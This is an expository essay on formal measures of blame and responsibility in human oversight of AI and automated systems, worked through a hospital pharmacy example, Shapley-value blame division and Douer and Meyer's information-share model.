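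An investigator judging the hospital needs a separate calculation for its decision to cut staff. Suppose pharmacists checked every draft carefully before the cuts and none afterwards. For a single ordinary draft, the cuts raised the chance of harm by only 0.007. But the hospital was deciding about thousands of drafts at once, and the result depends heavily on how the investigator describes the harm. Over 10,000 drafts, about 30 patients come to harm with careful checks and about 100 without them. If the harm is "at least one patient is hurt", it was almost certain with or without the cuts, so δ is close to 0. If the harm is "more than 60 patients are hurt", it was very unlikely before the cuts and almost certain after them, so δ is close to 1, assuming the errors are independent. The second description is better because it reflects what the cuts changed. The investigator would still have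 to decide how far the money saved excuses the hospital.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a rule that always assigns all of the responsibility. Each party gets a weight based on how much it contributed and what it could reasonably have foreseen, and the institution gets whatever is left. Reducing the pharmacist's weight would therefore increase the hospital's, unless another party's weight rose instead. This could work well for compensation, but it is a poor measure of wrongdoing, because a hospital that had staffed its pharmacy generously would still be responsible for the remainder when an error was just bad luck.

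Baum and colleagues give a different reason for holding someone answerable without fault. They argue that a person who deploys an AI agent must answer for what it does because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. The argument also seems to apply to a hospital that chose the software and set the staffing levels.

### Intention

Neither measure depends on whether the person wanted the harm to happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action been unable to affect it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. He would not have planted it if it could not have affected whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it even if Sibella had been safe. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

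A hurried pharmacist does not intend the harm, because she would have approved the draft even if doing so could not hurt anyone. Another pharmacist with the same beliefs and costs who approved an ordinary draft hoping it would kill the patient would have the same degree of blameworthiness, 0.0028. A fair judgment has to treat them differently, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to combine intention with blameworthiness.

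### Beliefs and costs for an AI system

To calculate an AI system's blameworthiness, an investigator has to decide what counts as its beliefs and costs. Beckers represents an AI's beliefs as probabilities over causal models, and treats any action that results from its program running correctly as under its control. This definition does not require the system to understand anything.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, use a similarly modest idea of knowledge. In their example, a truck's brakes fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of a car could avoid a collision by either slowing down or speeding up, depending on the truck's speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and they collide. Naumov and Tao say she is not blameable, because she did not know how to prevent the collision. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would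 be blameable for the same mistake. Their test works less well for the pharmacist, because she always knows she can prevent harm by rejecting the draft. She would therefore be blameable for every wrong draft she approved, whether or not it was marked.

If the drafting system's own error estimates count as its beliefs, its degree of blame for a wrong draft is 0.30 if it marked the draft and 0.004 if it did not. The system would get more blame for an error it warned about than for one it missed, and its developer could lower its blame by making it overconfident. Using the probabilities the system should have had would remove this incentive, but someone would have to work them out.

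The system's estimates are more promising as evidence about people. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer cannot credibly call a harm unforeseeable if its own system could predict it. The 30% estimate would then help show what the developer should have known, without blaming software.

Cost is harder to interpret for an AI system, because software does not get tired or risk its life. One could count the reward that the system would lose by acting more safely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies artificial agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they might incur. But if lost reward counted as a cost, a developer could make an AI system less blameworthy by rewarding it more for speed. The lost reward is only a number that the developer chose, not a real burden like the pharmacist's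 extra effort, which may excuse her.

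## How can a group's blame be split into shares that add up?

The degree of blameworthiness compares what each person did with that person's own alternatives, so everyone in a group can score close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give the example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die. No fisherman could have changed the chance of this by much, so each one's blameworthiness is near 0. Judging them by the beliefs they should have had doesn't raise their scores, because their actual beliefs were correct. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

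The two pharmacists who each counted on the other to approve a marked draft are in the same position. Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by working out how blameworthy the whole group is, then dividing that number among its members.

### How blameworthy is the group?

A group's alternatives are the things its members could have brought about by coordinating. The fishermen might have fined anyone who overfished, lobbied for legal limits or installed sensors to monitor catches. Friedenberg and Halpern think it may be impossible to model all such steps in detail, so they represent each attempt to coordinate by its cost and the resulting probabilities of what happens. They then use the formula for one person, except that δ is how much the coordination would have lowered the chance of harm, and the extra cost includes the effort of arranging it.

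The group's blameworthiness is its highest score across all the alternatives it could have brought about. This depends on whether the members could have coordinated and how hard that would have been, not on whether they would have wanted to. A group of fishermen would have blameworthiness close to 0 if no two of them spoke the same language, because coordinating would be so hard, but high blameworthiness if they could easily have imposed an effective fine.

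Suppose the two pharmacists would both have rejected the marked draft after a short conversation that took almost no effort. Neither could have changed the 30% chance of harm alone, but together they could have removed it, so the pair's blameworthiness is about 0.30. Since nothing distinguishes them, each gets 0.15. This matches their degree of blame and needs no weight like Beckers's α. But someone has to estimate how hard it would have been for them to coordinate, and the score would be close to 0 if they worked different shifts and couldn't practically reach each other.

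### Three axioms and one rule

The pharmacists' shares are easy to work out because the two are interchangeable. For other groups, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms that any division of blame should satisfy:

- Efficiency: the members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- Symmetry: a member's share does not depend on her name, so members in identical positions get identical shares.
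- Strong monotonicity: if a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every possible subgroup in one situation as in another, her share is at least as large in the first situation.

The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only one rule satisfies all three. It is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To compute it, imagine the members joining the group one at a time, and record how much each adds to the group's blameworthiness on joining. Then do the same for every possible order and average each member's additions. With two members, A and B, there are only two orders, so

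A's share = ½ × (A's blameworthiness alone) + ½ × (blameworthiness of both − B's alone).

Friedenberg and Halpern try the rule on a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone thinks the bill should pass, but members may have their own reasons to vote no, such as their constituents' opinions. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and it fails. Member 1 had thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100n, which would raise each member's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The table compares her with three other members:

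| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blameworthiness | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Thought pressure would add only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 2 gets more blame than member 1 because she could have done the right thing more easily. Member 6 gets a little even though she voted yes, since she could have put pressure on the others. Member 3's result is less intuitive. She thought the group could do less, so the group's blameworthiness falls. Her own share rises slightly, though, because her vote matters more if pressure doesn't work well.

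Each row is calculated separately from one member's beliefs, so the sum of the last column has no meaning. Given member 1's beliefs, the other six members are interchangeable, so they split the rest of the 0.390 equally, at about 0.053 each. That includes the two who voted yes, because she did not know how they would vote. An investigator who wants shares that add up therefore has to judge everyone by a single set of beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use.

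### The pharmacist and the developer

In the pharmacy case, the developer can take the software's place, since the developer had choices to make. Suppose the developer could have cut the error rate from 1% to 0.2% before releasing the system, and the pharmacist approved an ordinary draft without a careful check. We ignore all costs to keep the example simple, so we also have to leave out the option of rejecting the draft, which would otherwise always be the safest choice and seem to have no drawback.

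| Who acts differently | Chance of harm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0 |
| The pharmacist checks carefully | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| The developer cuts the error rate | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Both | 0.0006 | 0.0094 |

The separate reductions add up to 0.015, which is more than the whole chance of harm, because the two precautions would have prevented many of the same errors. The Shapley value avoids this double counting:

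pharmacist = ½ × 0.007 + ½ × (0.0094 − 0.008) = 0.0042,

developer = ½ × 0.008 + ½ × (0.0094 − 0.007) = 0.0052.

The pharmacist therefore gets 45% of the blame and the developer 55%. The remaining 0.0006 chance of harm is assigned to neither, since they could not have prevented it even by acting together.

If the pharmacist is so rushed that a check would catch only 10% of errors, she could have reduced the risk by only 0.001 on her own, and she and the developer together could have reduced it by 0.0082. Her share falls to 0.0006 (7%), and the developer's rises to 0.0076 (93%). This is roughly in line with Elish's critique of moral crumple zones, because a person with little control gets little of the blame and the rest goes to someone with more control.

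But the developer did not cause the rush. If the hospital did, it belongs in the calculation too. Suppose the hospital could have given the pharmacist enough time for her checks to catch 70% of errors again. The extra time would have made no difference unless she used it to check. Averaging over the six possible orders gives the pharmacist 0.0020 (21%), the hospital 0.0014 (15%) and the developer 0.0060 (64%).

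Adding the hospital more than triples the pharmacist's blame, from 0.0006 to 0.0020, because the two together could have prevented much more harm than she could alone, and the Shapley value assigns her part of that joint failure. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, by contrast, people blamed the user less when the story also mentioned a negligent developer. The increase in the pharmacist's blame seems unfair if she had no say over her workload. Friedenberg and Halpern's coordination costs could correct for it, since a high cost of getting the hospital to cooperate would reduce what the pair could have achieved, but the investigator would have to put a number on that cost.

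The shares also depend on what the investigator thinks each party could have done. In the example of the unhurried pharmacist and the developer, the pharmacist's share would be 83% instead of 45% if the developer could have cut the error rate only to 0.8%. If we count rejecting the draft as one of her options, still ignoring its cost, her share is 60%. The developer will often know best how much safer the system could have been, and it has an obvious reason to understate this.

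*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value to two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction, fail to brake and crash. If they had braked, the first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance, and either one stopping would have prevented the crash. The first car's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. These add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash if both had braked. The paper computes the shares slightly differently, but its method would give the same division in the pharmacy example, so it supports the basic method. The paper explicitly does not try to formalize moral responsibility.

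The car with better brakes gets more of the responsibility because it could have done more to prevent the crash. That is reasonable if nobody chose the brakes. But if a company had fitted the second car with cheap brakes, it would have lowered that car's share by making the car more dangerous. A pharmacist who let her skills decline would also get a smaller share. An investigator could prevent this by judging each party by the abilities it should have had, though someone would again have to decide what those were.

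### When better performance brings more blame

A good division of blame should also encourage people to do better. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) show that the Shapley value sometimes does the opposite. They study teams of artificial agents and divide the team's shortfall, which is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it got. One of their requirements, "performance monotonicity", is that an agent's blame should not increase if it changes its behavior and improves the team's result while the others carry on as before.

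The counterexample has two agents, each of which chooses 0, 1 or 2. The team scores 0 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 2 or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination scores 0.9. If both choose 0, the shortfall is 2, and either agent could have fixed it alone by choosing 2, so each gets a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the team's score rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. But the second agent can no longer improve the result on its own, so the first agent gets all 1.1 of the blame, which is more than before even though its choice improved the team's result.

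Something similar could happen in the pharmacy. Suppose a dose is far too high and two pharmacists each have a chance to correct it. If both ignore it, they share the blame. If one lowers the dose too little and releases the order before her colleague sees it, the patient suffers less, but that pharmacist bears all the blame for the remaining harm.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid penalizing improvements while satisfying efficiency (the shares add up), symmetry and a requirement that agents who could not have made any difference get no blame. Symmetry and the last requirement are hard to give up, so in practice the choice is between shares that add up and shares that never penalize an improvement.

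*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* is more favorable to the Shapley value. It finds that dividing damages this way gives injurers the best possible incentives, essentially because the victim gets full compensation. This is compatible with the counterexample, where the first agent could still have escaped all blame by choosing 2, so its best choice was also the best one for the team. The problem arises for someone who can improve but cannot reach the best action, perhaps because it is too costly or she doesn't know what it is, and many overseers are in that position.

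One of Triantafyllou and colleagues' experiments resembles human oversight, although both parties were software. One agent steered through a grid with dangerous squares, and a second could override it at a small penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using an estimate of how the first one behaved, and the researchers varied how accurate the estimate was. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could get less blame with an inaccurate estimate than with a correct one.

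### Three rival rules

One alternative is to blame each party for whatever it could have prevented alone, with everyone else acting as they did. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this "marginal contribution". It is close to the ordinary degree of blameworthiness with costs ignored, and it satisfies performance monotonicity. But the total blame can be too high, as with the 0.015 for the pharmacist and the developer, or too low, as with the fishermen.

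Like the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what a party adds to every possible subgroup of the others. It gives every subgroup equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subgroup size equal weight, however many subgroups of that size there are. The two rules agree when there are only two parties. With more parties, the Banzhaf shares may not add up to the group's total blame.

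Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule, "average participation", takes each possible subgroup and divides what it could have prevented equally among its members, leaving out anyone who could never have made a difference. It then averages the results over all the subgroups. Here are the four rules applied to the rushed pharmacist, the hospital and the developer:

| Rule | Pharmacist | Hospital | Developer | Total |
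|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.0020 | 0.0014 | 0.0060 | 0.0094 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.0024 | 0.0018 | 0.0064 | 0.0106 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 |
| Average participation | 0.0017 | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.0059 |

The three parties could together have reduced the 0.01 chance of harm by 0.0094. The Banzhaf index assigns them a total blame of more than 0.01. Marginal contribution assigns the hospital no blame, because extra time alone would have changed nothing. Average participation never assigns too much blame in total, but here it leaves more than a third of the avoidable harm unassigned. It also assigns the developer relatively little blame, because a subgroup's members split the blame equally even if one of them could have prevented nearly all the harm.

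Average participation assigns even less blame when more parties have to cooperate. In the hardest version of another experiment, all four agents had to move into a formation. Only one of the fifteen possible subgroups, the full team, could have done this, so the rule assigns just a fifteenth of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept this in exchange for better incentives, but warn that too little blame can encourage bad behavior.

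Average participation guarantees that an agent won't be penalized for performing better, but only if the same agents could have made a difference before and after the change. In the example with choices 0, 1 and 2, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when that agent improves. If the improvement had raised the team's score only to 0.1, the agent's blame would have risen to 1.27.

All four rules assume that the investigator knows how everyone behaved. For cases where she doesn't, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a safeguard called "Blackstone consistency", under which nobody gets more blame than they would if she knew the facts. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. One way to ensure Blackstone consistency is to give each party the lowest share that fits the evidence.

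Suppose the pharmacist has enough time, but the records do not show whether she checked the draft carefully. If she didn't, the Shapley shares are 0.0042 for her and 0.0052 for the developer, as before. If she did, she could have done nothing more, short of rejecting the draft, so her share is 0. The developer could have lowered the chance of harm from 0.003 to 0.0006, so its share is 0.0024. Using the lowest share for each, 0 and 0.0024, protects the pharmacist from unfair blame but may also more than halve the developer's blame. A hospital that kept better records would avoid this problem.

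### Does blame have to add up?

Some philosophers would reject efficiency itself. Cooper (1968), in *Collective Responsibility*, points out that the stamps in an old stamp collection are old too, but a stew can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is delicious by itself. He thinks blame is sometimes like the stew's deliciousness. His example is a tennis club that has to close because it lacks team spirit. The committee tries hard, members pay on time and people do their best to be friendly, but the social events are always miserable. Cooper holds that the club is to blame although no member is, because we judge clubs and people by different standards. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that he would probably reject their efficiency axiom.

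Cooper, unlike Friedenberg and Halpern, denies that someone must have been able to avoid an outcome to be responsible for it. He would blame a driver for a crash that the driver lacked the skill to avoid, because most drivers could have avoided it. Friedenberg and Halpern's method would assign the tennis club no blame if its members could not have saved it, so there would be nothing to divide.

The stew comparison fits the pharmacy less well than the tennis club, because we can say what each party at the pharmacy could have done and estimate how much difference it would have made. Cooper's point is stronger when everyone meets the usual standard. If the software is as accurate as its competitors, staffing is normal and the pharmacist checks as carefully as her colleagues do, an investigator may still be able to calculate how much harm each party could have prevented, but that would not show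 that any of them did wrong.

Michael Zimmerman objects more directly that there is no fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome, so one person's share need not shrink when others are also responsible. Suppose a hospital requires two pharmacists to approve each draft order, and both carelessly approve a wrong one. If we consider only the pharmacists, the Shapley value gives each of them half the blame, whereas a single pharmacist who made the same mistake would get all of it. Yet each of the two was just as careless as the single pharmacist and had just as much power to prevent the harm.

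The developer's share raises the same difficulty. The share was 0.0052 when the pharmacist skipped the check and 0.0024 when she checked carefully, although the developer released the same software both times. The software was arguably more dangerous in a hospital where nobody checked its drafts, which justifies a higher score if the developer could have foreseen the lack of checks. But this doesn't explain why one careless pharmacist should benefit from the carelessness of another.

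These objections are strong if the shares are supposed to measure how much blame each person deserves, but much weaker if the shares are for dividing compensation. A patient's loss is a fixed sum, and if each of two wrongdoers paid all of it, the patient would receive twice the loss. Someone therefore has to decide how much each party ends up paying, whatever the truth about moral responsibility. A hospital disciplining two careless pharmacists has no fixed total to divide, so it can reprimand each as severely as it would have reprimanded one alone.

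The Shapley value fits American injury law fairly well. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law, proposes that courts divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that a weighted version of the Shapley value corresponds to this two-step process. The weights let a court treat some parties as more at fault than others. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez build on Braham and van Hees's work and apply the unweighted rule to harms that had more causes than were needed to produce them.

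The shares depend heavily on the weights. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to its share of the damage. They show that weighted Shapley values always give acceptable judgments, and that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. In the pharmacy, a natural version of their test is that neither party should answer for more harm than it could have prevented alone. If the pharmacist is unhurried, her share can then be anywhere from 15% to 74%. The 45% figure comes from giving the two orders of joining equal weight. If the court gave three times as much weight to the order in which the pharmacist comes first, her share would be 60%. The test rules out extreme divisions, but the court still has to decide how serious each party's misconduct was.

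Weights also cannot make up for a lack of influence on the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ran a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash, while the other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided it by speeding. All four rules for dividing blame put it on the driver who obeyed the law. Weighting the Shapley value would not change this, because a party who could not have made a difference gets 0 whatever the weights. Likewise, a pharmacist who skips a required check gets no blame for the omission if the check could not have caught the error. To discipline her for it, the hospital would have to cite the duty she broke.

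## How much of the decision was the overseer's own?

The measures described so far compare what people did with what else they could have done. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, instead ask how well someone could predict an overseer's choices, over many decisions, from the machine's output alone. If the output determines every choice, they hold that the overseer contributes nothing of her own, even if every action needs her approval. Their Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model measures this contribution as the overseer's information share, a number between 0 and 1. The calculation doesn't require an accident, so a hospital could do it before anyone is harmed.

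### Computing the share

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X after someone learns Y.

If X is the human's decision and Y is the machine's output, the information share is

H(X|Y) / H(X).

It is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the decision, and 1 if the decision has nothing to do with the output.

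In the pharmacy case, X is whether the pharmacist rejects a draft and Y is whether the system marked it as uncertain. Suppose she rejects 70% of marked drafts and 2% of unmarked ones. Since the system marks 2% of drafts, she rejects 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.36% of them overall. The entropy of a choice between two options is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the chance of one of them. For p = 0.0336 this gives H(X) = 0.212. For a marked draft alone the entropy is 0.881, and for an unmarked one it is 0.141, so

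H(X|Y) = 0.02 × 0.881 + 0.98 × 0.141 = 0.156.

Her share is 0.156/0.212, or about 0.74, even though she rejects marked drafts 35 times as often as unmarked ones. This is because nearly all drafts are unmarked, and the absence of a mark does not help anyone predict which of those she will reject.

The numerator also equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the decision and the output taken together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints this as H(X,Y) − H(X), as do two other papers from their group. The misprinted formula gives 0.40 for this pharmacist instead of 0.74.

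Here is her share alongside those of some other pharmacists:

| What the pharmacist does | Marked drafts rejected | Unmarked drafts rejected | Uncertainty about her decisions | Uncertainty left once the mark is known | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often departs from the marks | 70% | 2% | 0.212 | 0.156 | 0.74 |
| Nearly always follows the marks | 99% | 0.1% | 0.146 | 0.013 | 0.09 |
| Carefully checks every draft | 21% | 0.3% | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.71 |
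| Carefully checks only marked drafts | 21% | 0% | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

Some of these results are sensible. The pharmacist who checks only marked drafts leaves part of her job to the system, and her share is about half that of the pharmacist who checks everything. But the coin tosser gets the highest possible share, although she approves half the wrong drafts and rejects half the correct ones. The share depends on how often an overseer rejects drafts, not on whether she rejects the right ones. Over 10,000 drafts, the pharmacist in the top row rejects 196 unmarked drafts. Those could include all 40 unmarked errors or none, and her share would be 0.74 either way.

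The last row is more worrying, because a pharmacist who clicks "approve" all day without looking is the kind of overseer a hospital would want to identify. Her share under the formula is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. If she rejected one draft in a thousand at random, her share would be 1.

The opposite problem affects a pharmacist who works beside a very good machine. Suppose a system marks exactly the drafts that are wrong, and she finds every error herself without looking at the marks. Her decisions match the marks, so her share is 0, the same as that of a colleague who just obeys them. Yet only she would catch the errors if the system failed. The formula credits the machine with everything the two agree on, which is why Douer and Meyer call the share the human's "unique" contribution.

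The share also depends on what the investigator counts as the machine's output, Y. Adding information to Y can lower H(X|Y) but never raise it. The full version of the model includes everything the machine observed, concluded and recommended. If Y were the whole draft and not just the mark, and a pharmacist rejected every dose above a certain limit, her decisions would be entirely predictable from the draft. Her share would then be 0, even if the limit was her own idea.

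### A weapon that asks permission

Douer and Meyer first applied the model to an imaginary weapon system that detects objects, classifies each as a target or not, and leaves the final decision to an operator. The operator and the machine use different information about an object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. One object in five is a target. The basic analysis assumes that the machine weighs each kind of mistake as the operator does, and that the operator knows the machine's accuracy and combines its classification with her own observation optimally.

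Her share then depends mainly on how well she and the machine can each tell targets from other objects, which engineers call sensitivity. Her share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. The measure gives her nearly all of the responsibility if the machine is less than a third as sensitive as she is. When they are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are highly sensitive and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

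The overseer's share can rise if she and the machine's designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from under 10% to 40–50% if her threshold for calling something a target is very different from the machine's. An operator who is much more afraid of hitting civilians than the designers were should therefore rely less on the machine, even though it is better than she is at identifying targets.

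Because the operator's share is so often low, Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". This is a good warning to regulators, but it doesn't follow that the operator should get little of the blame for a wrongful strike. In the model, she can veto every attack. If she authorizes one on a civilian vehicle, her authorization is a but-for cause of the deaths, with a degree of responsibility of 1, however predictable her decision was. Her low share means that a rational person in her position would usually follow the machine's recommendation, even though she could reject it.

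Douer and Meyer object to Chockler and Halpern's number because it applies to a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer has to plan for many possible events. That is a good reason to use the information share when designing a system, but the objection doesn't apply to investigating an accident, where the actions and outcome are known.

If time is ignored, the analysis also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. In practice, people seem to act differently depending on their role. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) found that users tended to contribute less when they supervised a machine's decisions than when the machine only advised them. An adapted version of the model generally matched their behavior.

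### Do people behave as the model predicts?

The weapon analysis assumes a perfectly rational operator. To find out how real people compare, Douer and Meyer had 60 students play quality inspectors in a factory. Each saw a series of rectangles representing items and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be taller. A light turned red if an automatic system classified the item as defective and green if not. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, and lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

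The researchers varied how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped, so that half of the participants were weak classifiers, with a sensitivity of 1, and half were strong ones, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Every participant worked with both a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time.

In a second experiment, 30 participants who were weak at classifying items worked with two strong systems. One used the threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other was so cautious that it flagged 99.6% of defective items but also 65% of good ones. Douer and Meyer (2022) report a third experiment in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. It repeated two of the first experiment's conditions with 30 new participants, each with an observer sitting behind them.

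The researchers computed a predicted share for a rational participant and a measured share from what participants actually did. They also asked participants how much they relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, then combined the answers into a 1-to-7 rating of felt responsibility.

| Experiment | Participant | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
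|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 1 | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 1 | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 2 | Weak | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |
| 3 | Weak | Weak | 69% | 81% | 4.5 |
| 3 | Weak | Strong | 12% | 49% | 2.5 |

The model correctly predicted which conditions would produce higher shares. Across the six conditions in the first two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. But a correlation can be high even when the predicted values are far off. The model predicted a share of 12% for weak classifiers with a strong system, but their measured share was between 43% and 49% in all three experiments.

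Douer and Meyer explain that these participants overestimated their own ability and trusted the system too little. This gave them a larger share of the decisions but made those decisions less accurate. In the first experiment, participants and the strong system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so participants would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

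A system's designer can also cause this problem. The overcautious system raised the participants' share from 43% to 85%, but their combined sensitivity fell from 2.0 to 1.0, which is what they had with no help. Douer and Meyer propose the share as a measure of how meaningful a person's involvement is. A company that had to meet a minimum share could do so by giving its overseers a system that raised too many false alarms.

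Felt responsibility followed the measured share closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the same six conditions. It depended more on how good participants thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. Most of the questions were also about reliance, which is close to what the share measures, rather than blame. Participants separately rated whether a human who used the system "remains responsible" for the classification. In the first experiment, weak classifiers who had used the strong system gave this an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Douer and Meyer rescale the two sets of answers and conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves. The original answers suggest instead that people can think a human contributed little and still hold her responsible.

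All three experiments took place in the same laboratory, mostly with engineering students. Participants had a simple task and learned after every decision whether they had been right. A pharmacist may never find out about an error she approved, so she would find it harder to learn how far to trust the system.

### A dairy operator who obeyed the alarm

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. Pressing the button then ruins the milk.

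The operator can leave the control room and climb the tank to look, but that delays production by 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels. Flushing a tank with milk in it costs about 5,000 shekels. Since 99.975% of alerts are correct, and the operators thought they could judge a tank's state from memory only about 90% of the time, an operator who suspects a false alarm will almost always be wrong. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who does so has an information share of 0.

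The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In one, an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. A control room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the chief financial officer all held him fully responsible. In another, an operator doubted an alert that a tank was empty and went to check, but the alert was correct. The supervisor, the financial officer and a production worker held him responsible for the delay. It seems that an operator at this factory could be blamed whether or not he trusted the sensor.

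Because there were only five respondents, Douer and colleagues rightly call the ratings anecdotal. They suggest that managers look too much at the person and too little at the situation. The third laboratory experiment only partly supports this. Observers did not rate participants as more responsible overall, but when the system was strong, their ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1, while participants' own ratings fell from 4.5 to 2.5. Observers therefore seem to have made too little allowance for how good the system was.

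The managers may also have been partly right about the ruined milk. The supervisor had filled the tank half an hour before the alert, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. An alert so soon after a refill is far more likely to be false than an ordinary one. The supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what the operator knew or could easily have found out about this tank, so we can't judge it from a share of 0 across all alerts.

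### From an average to one accident

The same problem arises for any overseer. The pharmacist who nearly always follows the marks has a share of 0.09, but she overrides the system and approves two of the 200 marked drafts. If one of those two harms a patient, the decision to approve it was very much her own, though an average that mostly reflects the other 9,998 drafts would make it look like the machine's.

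Douer and Meyer acknowledge this limit and several others. The formula requires the human and the machine to behave consistently over time, so it does not fit someone who is still learning or getting tired. They suggest using only records from stable periods, or recalculating the share to see whether it stabilizes. The model also ignores how long decisions take. Saad and Meyer, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extend the model to situations that change while the person is deciding.

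Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two measures of human responsibility for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They motivate the measures with the case of UBS, a Swiss bank that lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorized deals in 2011. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk system, and its chief executive resigned. Whether ignoring the warning was a serious mistake depends partly on how often such warnings were false and what else the staff knew.

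One of the new measures is the person's share of the information behind the decision. The investigator works out the probability that something was wrong from the machine's output alone, from the person's observations alone, and from both together. The closer the combined probability is to the one from her observations alone, the larger her share. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system reports a problem, which by itself implies a 72% chance that there is one. The person sees strong signs that all is well, which by themselves imply a chance of only 1%. Together they give 8%, and the person's share is 79%.

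The other measure is how reasonable the action was. The investigator estimates the expected payoff of each option, given everything the person knew, and computes

e^(payoff of the chosen action) / e^(payoff of the best action).

The best action scores 1 and much worse ones score close to 0. In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed problem loses 20. Ignoring the warning has an expected value of 7.6 points and acting on it has −8.4, so ignoring it scores 1, even though the warning turned out to be right. Scoring actions by their expected value protects people from blame for reasonable decisions that end badly.

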